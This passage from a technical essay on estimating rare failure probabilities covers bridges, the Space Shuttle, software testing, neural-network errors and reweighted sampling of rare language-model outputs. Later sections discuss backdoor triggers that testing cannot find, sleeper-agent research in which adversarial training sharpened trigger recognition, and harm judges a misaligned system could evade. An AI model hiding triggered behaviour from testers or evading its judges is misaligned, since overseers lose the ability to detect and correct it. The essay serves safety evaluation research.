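A ratio of three between medians is weak evidence that the calculations are accurate. The calculations leave out hidden safety, which makes their probabilities too high, and human error, which makes them too low, so the two mistakes may partly cancel. The individual calculations in Proske and Schmid's collection range from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁹ per year. If the lowest figure applied to all of the world's roughly 1.3 billion buildings, one failure would be expected about every eight billion years. Proske and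 Schmid also found high collapse frequencies in several developing countries, which other researchers often attribute to errors and lack of training. If they are right, a safety concept that leaves out human error is of limited use there.

Models can omit physical causes too. In *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, Proske (2019) identifies accidental loads, such as floods, as the main cause of bridge collapses. In July 2021, floods in Germany brought down at least 62 bridges. An engineer who calculated only the chance of traffic overloading the deck would miss the main cause, and drawing more samples from the same model would not reveal it.

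### How building codes compensate

Building codes don't need the calculated probabilities to be right in absolute terms, because code writers choose the target reliability index partly by looking at structures that have already performed well. The Joint Research Centre cites ISO 2394, an international standard that recommends calibrating acceptable failure probabilities against well-established cases that experience has shown to be reliable enough.

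Suppose bridges of a familiar type have stood for decades, and the standard calculation gives them a reliability index of 3.8. If a new bridge of the same type also gets 3.8, it should be about as safe as the old ones. This holds even if both calculated failure probabilities are wrong by a factor of 100, as long as they are wrong for the same reasons.

In the strength-and-load example, the index was 3.54. The Eurocodes, the European building standards, suggest a target of 3.8 over 50 years for the middle of three consequence classes. Reaching it would mean raising the mean strength from 10 to about 10.4. Most designers never do this calculation. Instead, code writers convert the target into partial factors, which multiply the loads and divide the strengths, and choose them to suit a large class of structures.

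Calculated probabilities are therefore more useful for ranking similar designs than for predicting how often they fail. *Reliability Requirements* likewise treats a calculated risk as a comparative measure that belongs to the analysis, not to the structure. Even the ranking can be wrong if the omitted causes affect the designs differently. Suppose a familiar design has a notional failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and a novel one has 10⁻⁶, but construction mistakes add 10⁻⁵ to the first and 10⁻⁴ to the second. The novel design is then about five times as likely to fail as the familiar one.

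Other protections depend even less on the model. A safety factor, such as designing a beam to carry three times its expected load, helps against anything that raises the load or weakens the material, including causes nobody has thought of. Component tests show where materials and parts actually break. Inspectors can find cracks before a collapse, and ductile parts, which bend before they break, may give people time to leave.

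The evidence from structural engineering mostly supports the claim that engineers have built trustworthy structures with the help of estimates of very small probabilities, usually without relying on the estimates' absolute values. This is weaker than the first premise of the argument by analogy, which was that physicists and engineers have obtained trustworthy estimates of such probabilities.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

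Engineers have no long record of similar designs to calibrate against when they assess a new kind of vehicle, such as the Space Shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in 1986 for the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*, describes how widely the estimates differed. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

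Estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much. The manufacturer's engineers gave 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again gave 1 in 100,000.

Feynman preferred to start from past failures. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and slightly below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that gave each engine about a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

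A partial model gave false confidence in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had already failed. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but part of it was a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half. Breitung cites the *Challenger* disaster as a well-known example of dangerous extrapolation.

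NASA also loosened its testing standards. At first, it approved an engine part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. For certain turbine blades, it later set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. It justified this by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure.

The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011. NASA lost two vehicles, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* in 2003. Only the 110 flights after *Challenger* are a fair test, since Feynman wrote after that loss. The chance of at least one loss in those 110 flights is 67% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it is 1 in 100,000. The record counts heavily against the managers' figure, although one loss is too few to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 50 or 1 in 300.

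*Columbia* broke up because foam from the external fuel tank had damaged its wing. The inquiry that Feynman described had covered the boosters, the main engines and the avionics, but had not similarly studied the tank or the rest of the orbiter. An estimate of about 1 in 100 was still roughly right. A count of past rocket failures includes those from causes that nobody has listed, which may be why it predicted the risk better than confidence in the design did.

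### Software has no stress to measure

A program fails when an input exposes a design fault, not because it wears out, so its probability of failure depends on how often such inputs arrive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why this probability is hard to estimate. A beam that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold nine, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 10 correctly may still fail at 9.5, because its output can change abruptly with its input. Software failures come from particular combinations of events, and usually not from too much of some identifiable stress.

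This rules out much of the way engineers protect structures. They can't build in a margin by testing software at three times its normal stress if nobody can say what the stress is. Software also usually has no limit-state function that falls steadily as failure approaches, so there is no obvious score to use for splitting.

That leaves testing on realistic inputs. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the analyst has no other reason to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

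t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. These estimates assume that the test inputs resemble those in actual use, an assumption that may also fail for neural networks.

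Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the software until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how much the rate drops each time programmers fix a bug. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted trend implied that, if the program received ten inputs per second, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data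 showing that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### Why independent versions fail together

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input. At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the hourly probability could be as high as 0.5%.

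Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons for this. Different programmers can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose all failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version independently fails 7% of the time. The average failure rate is again 0.07%, but any two versions fail together on about 49 inputs in a million. Multiplying their average rates would give 0.49 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100.

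Ordinary testing can't rule out a smaller dependence. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system has a joint failure once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failures, but an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. This is the same problem as the cold spell in the discussion of large deviations, but here engineers have no equivalent of weather records to consult.

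Identical copies are even more likely to fail together. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, discuss why software is especially prone to failures in which one cause disables several components. Having four main computers protected the Shuttle against broken hardware but not against a fault in the program, because all four ran the same one. Feynman nonetheless judged that the program was checked to the highest standard. One group wrote it, and a separate group tested it as a hostile customer would.

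### Objections and later practice

One objection is that computers can run tests much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept this for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aviation standard takes 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs per second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible, but say that other doubts then matter more. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program can't recognise the relevant failures, a billion successful tests will not remove that doubt.

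Some safety engineers object to any use of probabilities for design faults, because they think no one can estimate these probabilities and that trying encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers still have to decide which practices make accidents less frequent, and that this is a question about probability. The failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim depends on the system and the evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed a universal limit, although readers often credit them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand.

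The safety record of scheduled air travel is a more serious challenge to the 1993 argument, though the two are compatible. Strigini (2025) describes scheduled air travel as remarkably safe, even though regulators approved its software without a convincing demonstration of the required failure rates. According to the 1993 argument, good engineering might achieve very high reliability, but nobody could know that it had until the system had been in use for a very long time.

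Regulators mostly responded by asking for something other than a measured failure rate. The aviation standard DO-178B prescribes careful development and documentation but sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available estimation method could be trusted. Under British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s, assessors could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safety mechanism. Two mechanisms that each failed once in 10,000 demands could together reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per demand, but only if they failed independently.

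IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends stricter practices for more critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also highly recommends statistical testing at the most critical level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still disagreed about what compliance proved about a system's reliability. Meanwhile, the required failure probability had fallen from 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, to 10⁻⁹ for a later design.

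Some regulators now ask for a safety case, in which the developer has to argue from evidence about the particular system that it is safe. Littlewood and Strigini would like such arguments to address separately how likely the program is to have no faults and how often it would fail if it has any. Proofs and careful reviews mainly help answer the first question, and testing the second. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether the software itself has to meet such extreme reliability targets.

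### Learning from real failures

Engineers get far more feedback from failures of buildings than from failures of aircraft systems. At Proske and Schmid's rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about 4,300 of the world's buildings collapse each year even without earthquakes and floods. Investigators can study many of these collapses and revise the codes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an aircraft system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at all in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the true rate were ten times higher, the fleet would have about one failure on average in that time, so its owners might never discover that the rate was higher.

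Engineers can therefore rely on a partial model only if similar systems also fail often enough for people to learn from them. The model has to include the main causes of failure, unless margins or inspections cover the causes it omits. A failure can reveal a missing cause, as when bridge designers learn from a flood to allow for the river. But if even one failure would be unacceptable, engineers have to identify the cause in advance.

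## Is there a gradual path to a network's rare output?

Splitting and the search for a design point both need a measurable quantity that changes steadily on the way to the event. They also work best when a few regions contain most of the event's probability. Littlewood and Strigini argued that ordinary software usually has no quantity that changes steadily in this way. A neural network is also a program, but it mainly multiplies and adds numbers, so a small change in its input often changes its output only slightly. This gives some networks, but not all, a gradual path to their rare outputs.

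### Nearly flat boundaries in image classifiers

Image classifiers have an obvious score. For each possible label, the network computes a number called a logit, and it picks the label with the highest one. The score is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the correct label's logit, so it is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. This is an engineer's limit-state function with the sign reversed, and computing it takes only one run of the network per input. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2018) defined a network's failure probability from scores of this kind and estimated it by splitting. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same definition.

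Every classifier has a margin, but splitting needs one that rises fairly steadily as the input moves towards an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, provided some evidence that image classifiers behave this way. They added Gaussian noise to images, measured how often classifiers mislabelled the noisy copies, and compared this error rate with the distance from the original image to the nearest error they could find.

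If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, one of these quantities determines the other. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each number that makes up the image, and let μ be the error rate, below one half. The errors then fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, at a distance from the original image of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Engineers find the distance d and use the first-order formula, Φ(−β) with β = d/σ, to calculate the probability. Ford and colleagues used the same formula in reverse to calculate the distance from a measured probability.

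For example, let σ be 0.1 and the error rate 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than that, even though the network labels 99% of noisy copies correctly. According to this calculation, researchers should have expected from the error rates in noise that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could fool a classifier, a finding that had surprised them.

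Ford and colleagues tested the relation on networks trained on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then followed the network's slopes to search for a nearby error. Most images fell close to the line for a flat boundary. The largest departure came from a network trained on deliberately altered images (adversarial training), whose nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits didn't fit the pattern at all. It resisted small changes, but in strong Gaussian noise it labelled only 78% of digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

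The formula looks less accurate when it is used as engineers would use it, to estimate the error rate from the distance to the nearest error. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. Using 0.189 in the formula gives an error rate of 0.9%, nine times too high. The same percentage error in the distance would turn a true probability of 10⁻⁹ into an estimate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The published comparisons use error rates around 0.1% to 1%, which ordinary sampling can measure easily, so they don't test whether the boundary stays flat enough for much rarer errors.

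The panda picture also had more than one kind of error nearby, so a search for "miniature poodle" alone would have missed others. When Ford and colleagues searched for any wrong label instead, they found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

Another of their results doesn't assume a flat boundary. By a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever shape the errors form. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues examined came close to it. Rearranging the inequality gives an upper bound on the error rate. If at least half of the noisy copies are a distance m or more from every error, then

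μ ≤ Φ(−m/σ)

With m = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the error rate is at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst could in principle establish this from ordinary samples without ever seeing a failure. But the analyst would have to prove that no error lies within 0.5 of any sampled copy, and a search that finds no errors doesn't prove this.

Later work suggests that these results may not carry over to images a network would meet in practice. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) wrote a program that draws curves and trained a network on 66 million of the drawings to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Barely visible changes to the pixels cut the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. But when they searched only among pictures the program could have drawn, their most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%. Training on noisy images gave a similar improvement. Most of the nearby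 errors were therefore pictures the program would never produce. The half-space relation describes errors under added noise, and the failure probability for real pictures could be very different.

The drawings themselves still showed some sign of a gradual path. About 53% of the drawings the network got wrong were very close to the true border between crossing and not crossing, compared with 6% of all drawings. Distance to that border would be a sensible score, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers, which is rarely possible outside an artificial task. Larger changes to a curve also didn't steadily lower the network's accuracy, because a big enough change could make the drawing easier to classify.

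### Finding every dominating point

The panda example shows why finding one nearby error isn't enough. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that finds all the important errors. It applies to networks built from piecewise linear units, which typically output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function of its input.

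Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the network fails when its output reaches a threshold. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the most likely input on which the network fails. This is the first dominating point.
2. Draw the plane through that point at right angles to the line from the origin, and set aside everything on the far side.
3. Find the most likely failing input in what remains, add it to the list, and cut away the far side of its plane too. Repeat until no failing inputs remain.
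4. Use importance sampling, drawing from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the points found.

Each search is a mixed-integer programming problem, an optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are zeros and ones that record whether each unit is off or on. Software for such problems can prove that no failing input remains, which an ordinary search from several starting points cannot do.

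That proof rules out the missed region described earlier, where a single draw could have had a weight in the billions. Every failing input lies beyond at least one of the planes, so its weight is at most r exp(−β²/2), where r is the number of dominating points and β is the distance to the nearest. With 217 points and β = 5, that limit is about 0.0008, so no rare draw can overturn the estimate.

Bai and colleagues also prove that the sampling is efficient. As the failure threshold rises, the failure probability shrinks exponentially, but the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a power of the threshold. The proof doesn't cover the time needed to find the dominating points.

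The networks in the experiments were small. Two had only two inputs and between 150 and 200 units. One of these had a single dominating point, and the other had two. The most realistic network used ten measurements to sort telescope images and had two hidden layers of 20 units each. The method found 217 dominating points around a single image, and 50,000 draws then gave narrow error bars.

These results only partly support the idea that a few regions dominate. The nearest point determines how fast the probability shrinks as failures get rarer, as large deviations theory predicts. But even in a network with only 40 hidden units, the probability could be as much as 217 times the first-order estimate from that point alone.

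Larger networks are much harder to search. The size of the optimisation problem grows linearly with the number of units, but each extra unit doubles the number of on-off patterns, so 40 units have about a trillion. The software can usually rule out most patterns without checking each one, but no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Each new dominating point also requires another search with an additional constraint. Large language models have far more units, many of which aren't piecewise linear, and they take text as input instead of normally distributed numbers.

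*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes another way to avoid missing a region of failing inputs. Its algorithm uses the network's weights to calculate a region that contains every failing input, and usually some harmless ones, then uses importance sampling to correct for the excess. If the calculated region is much too big, most draws from it will be harmless and the estimate will need more draws.

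Both methods require the weights and the input distribution, but not an account of what the network computes. An analyst could find all 217 dominating points without knowing what any of the 40 units does. Chemists' simulations likewise require a description of the system but not an explanation of its behavior.

### Triggers with no partial credit

A rare output can also have no gradual path to it. For example, a network might read 64 random bits and misbehave on exactly one pattern, which has probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. But if the network counts how many bits match the pattern, splitting can use that count as its score. Inputs with 40 matches lead to inputs with 45, and so on up to 64. If the draws at each level were independent, fewer than a million would give 10% accuracy, while plain sampling would need about 2 × 10²¹.

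Suppose instead that the network scrambles the 64 bits, as SHA-256 does, and compares the result with a stored value. An input with 63 of the 64 bits right then scores no higher than a random one, so splitting has no useful intermediate thresholds. The network's slopes don't help either, because they are zero or unrelated to the trigger. If the margin varies a little for other reasons, splitting will select inputs with slightly higher margins and then get stuck.

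The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a network that acts catastrophically only if its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The input sets a list of variables to true or false, and the formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true", which must all be true. If the network's output reveals only whether the input satisfies the formula, it doesn't distinguish an input that fails one clause from one that fails fifty.

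Someone who can read the formula in the weights could score each input by the number of clauses it makes true, but this score can be misleading. In hard formulas, an input can satisfy all but one clause and still differ from every solution in many variables. Splitting would then concentrate its samples around such inputs, much as it followed the wrong failure mode in Breitung's counterexample.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed an example in which even a perfect understanding of a network doesn't help anyone find the input that triggers its bad behaviour. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has publicly identified. A network could behave well until its input contains those two primes, and it can check for them with a single multiplication. A tester who knows all this still has to factor the number to produce the bad behaviour.

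Scoring each guess by how close its product comes to RSA-2048 would not reliably lead the tester to the factors, as a smaller number shows. The factors of 10,403 are 101 and 103. The guess 50 × 208 gives 10,400, which is only 3 away, although both numbers are far from the factors. The guess 101 × 102 has one factor right and the other off by one, but it would score worse because its product, 10,302, is 101 away.

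RSA-2048 may eventually be factored. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a smaller number in the same series (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). On 1 December, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it would be roughly 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the affected systems.

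The example works with any puzzle whose solution is hard to find and easy to check, so the problem would remain even if RSA were broken. Newer encryption systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, could supply such puzzles. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems.

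Someone who understands the network can estimate the probability of its rare output without being able to find the input that triggers it. Anyone who recognises the multiplication check knows that a random 1,024-bit number is one of the two factors of RSA-2048 with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁸. As with SHA-256, an estimate is possible even though guided sampling fails. The estimate applies only to random inputs, though, and if somebody published the factors, anyone could use them to trigger the output.

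### Worst cases and trained networks

Such examples are closely related to a general result about how hard estimation can be. With 10,000 random draws, we can usually estimate any probability to within about 0.01, but estimating a tiny probability to within, say, a factor of two is hard. An algorithm that could do this for every network could distinguish a probability of zero from a positive one, and so could determine whether any given logic formula has a solution.

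That problem, called 3-SAT, is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers doubt this, but nobody has proved it either way. Ford and colleagues note that finding the exact distance from an image to its nearest error is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT.

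Results like these are about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm gives accurate estimates for every network, but one might still work for most of the networks that people train. The problem Bai and colleagues were solving is also hard in general, but their software found all 217 points. That is encouraging for small classifiers but is little evidence about large networks.

ARC accepts that accurate estimates are out of reach in general, but argues that reasonable ones may be enough. For example, in a formula with 300 clauses, each containing three different variables, a random input makes any one clause true with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, that the whole formula is true. This estimate could be badly wrong for a particular formula, but it is exactly right on average if a coin toss decides whether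 each variable in each clause is negated.

An estimator can improve on this by using the formula's structure. If one variable appears in 20 of the clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20. Allowing for this raises the estimate about sevenfold, to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, without requiring a solution to be found.

ARC also considers a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to have one trigger or none, when it is infeasible to find out which. ARC suggests estimating the trigger probability as 1/(2N). If there is a trigger, this is too low by only a factor of two. If there isn't, the true probability is zero, so the estimate is too high by an infinite factor but still tiny. An estimator that returns zero whenever it finds no trigger would do worse, because it would miss any trigger that does exist.

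However, training doesn't choose a network at random. If training had favoured formulas with many solutions, the estimate for a random formula would be far too low. ARC hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update it with all the information that training used to produce the weights. ARC argues that using this information should be feasible because training is a feasible computation. This is a plausible research aim, but not yet a method. It is hard to say exactly what information training used, or how to tell whether an estimate includes everything relevant.

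Ordinary networks probably contain few hidden triggers of this kind, because training also relies on partial credit, since it adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss. If the factors of RSA-2048 never appear in the training data and near misses have no effect, nothing pushes the weights towards that trigger, so an ordinary classifier is very unlikely to acquire it by accident.

This argument has exceptions. Someone who knows a trigger can plant it by including it in the training data. A network that has learned to multiply and follow plans for other tasks could also check for the factors without being trained to do so.

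Further training can also remove the partial credit a search gets for near misses. The blogger thezvi, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, quotes researchers who planted triggers for unsafe behaviour in language models and found that adversarial training meant to remove the behaviour could instead teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. If near misses stop producing the behaviour while the real trigger still works, the behaviour becomes rarer in tests, but a search also loses clues that might have led to the trigger.

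## Reweighted sampling of rare language-model responses

A language model can produce rare responses even when its input stays the same. It writes a response one token at a time, and normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. The same request can therefore produce thousands of refusals and then one harmful answer. Estimating how often this happens resembles the chemist's problem with freezing water. The randomness comes from the system itself, and anyone who can run the model can compute the exact probabilities that govern it.

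### Where the exact weights come from

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let p be the original model and q an altered version in which the event is common. An analyst who draws a response from q can run both models over it and compute its weight,

p(x)/q(x) = the product, over all tokens, of (the token's probability under p) / (its probability under q)

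Nothing in this formula has to be estimated. A simulated liquid is harder to work with, because its energy gives only relative probabilities.

Small differences between the altered model q and the original model p multiply across tokens. If q makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than p does, the response gets a weight of about 1/14,000. Over 10,000 tokens, a difference of 0.1% per token gives a weight of about 1/22,000. The altered model therefore has to stay close to the original, especially when responses are long.

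Transition path sampling also works on language-model responses, because a response is a trajectory that an analyst can cut at any token and regenerate from there. To sample responses in proportion to p(x)exp(ks(x)), where p is the original model's distribution, s is a score and k sets the strength of the tilt, the analyst cuts the current response at a random token and has the original model write a new ending. The model proposes each ending with its probability under p, so these probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. For responses of equal length, the sampler accepts the new one with probability min(1, exp(k(s_new − s_old))). The analyst therefore needs only the text and its score, not the token probabilities.

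### The tails of a small story model

Dorman and colleagues used this sampler on TinyStories-8M, a model of a few million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Every completion continued the words "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" for 100 tokens. One of their two scores was the logarithm of the completion's probability. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates how old a reader has to be to follow a text:

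4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six, and 14 to a university student. High scores are a mild stand-in for unwanted behaviour, since the model is supposed to write for small children.

For each score, the researchers stepped through ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction, with 400,000 completions per tilt. They combined these with 200,000 ordinary completions using MBAR, the rule chemists use to combine umbrella-sampling windows. Each step regrows only about 50 tokens on average, so the eight million tilted completions required roughly 400 million tokens. For comparison, they used the same number of tokens to generate 4.2 million ordinary completions.

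The ordinary completions left many intervals in the tails empty or nearly empty. The joined estimate covered the whole range, reached densities orders of magnitude lower, and had much narrower relative error bars in the tails. Both distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, so a normal curve fitted to the bulk of the completions would have given the wrong tail. Dorman and colleagues note that such distributions are common when the parts of a system depend on one another, as successive tokens do.

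Many of the completions that scored as hardest to read were nonsense. One featured a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. The model gave such text a fairly high probability, although its training stories contain nothing like it. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model resorts to repetition when the text no longer resembles those stories.

The readability formula gives this a high score because it counts letters. A text of 60 four-letter words in five sentences scores 3.4, and adding a single 100-letter word raises the score to 10.9. The sampler had correctly found the tail of the formula's scores, but the formula measures the difficulty of prose poorly, and reweighting can't correct a badly defined event.

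To check convergence, the researchers discarded the first tenth of each run and compared parallel runs at the same tilt, dropping any tilt at which the runs disagreed too much. They also confirmed that neighbouring tilts overlapped, and compared estimates from the full runs with estimates from only the first half of each. In some tail intervals, the difference was almost as large as the estimate, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those values.

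Strongly tilted runs often got stuck in repetitive text. When the sampler cuts a response near the beginning and replaces everything after the cut, it discards nearly all the text that made the score extreme. It therefore usually rejects the replacement, and the opening rarely changes. If a different opening led to another kind of high-scoring text, a stuck run would be unlikely to find it.

Dorman and colleagues also warn that tilting does not work on a yes-or-no property. Until a run has produced the event, every completion scores zero and tilting gives them all equal weight, so finding the first example takes about as long as it does with ordinary sampling. They recommend tilting by a smooth proxy instead, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. The weights correct for the proxy's inaccuracy, but someone still has to think of a proxy that increases as completions get closer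 to the event.

### Drawing from a less safe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid the search for a graded score by sampling from an altered model that gives harmful responses much more often. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, to five safety-trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, without any tricks to get round the safety training. A separate judge model scored each response for harm.

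Ordinary testing missed most of the requests that could produce harmful responses from these models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

The altered model must be unsafe enough to produce harmful responses often, but not so unsafe that it writes things the original would almost never write, because then a few samples with unusually large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore compared many settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that best matched the original model's harmful responses.

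Estimates from 1,000 weighted draws per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and estimating probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws, in which ordinary sampling would usually find no examples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 innocent but leading questions. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

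This evidence covers probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴, because the comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary draws contained no harmful response. The omission also distorts the comparison near that limit. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a one in ten chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, or at least ten times too high.

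Some published estimates are far smaller. For Phi-4 and a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹². For a rewording with nearly the same meaning, it is 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. Ordinary sampling supported the high estimates for reworded requests, but checking the low one would take too many samples to be feasible. The gap may therefore mean that Phi-4 is sensitive to wording, or that the altered model used for the estimate missed most of the ways Phi-4 answers the original request.

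Weighting cannot remove the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and the true probability of a harmful response to a request is 10⁻⁶, the estimate will settle near 10⁻⁴ however many responses the analyst draws. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that a judge misses.

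### Tests against known probabilities

To check estimates near 10⁻⁹, researchers need events whose probabilities they can find in some other way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly used the event that a particular token appears somewhere in a completion. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, including all those it doesn't pick. The researchers could therefore take an ordinary completion and add up the chosen token's probability at each step until the token first appeared. Averaged over completions, this sum equals the probability of the event:

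P(token v appears) = E[Σ p(v | text so far)], summing over the steps before v has appeared

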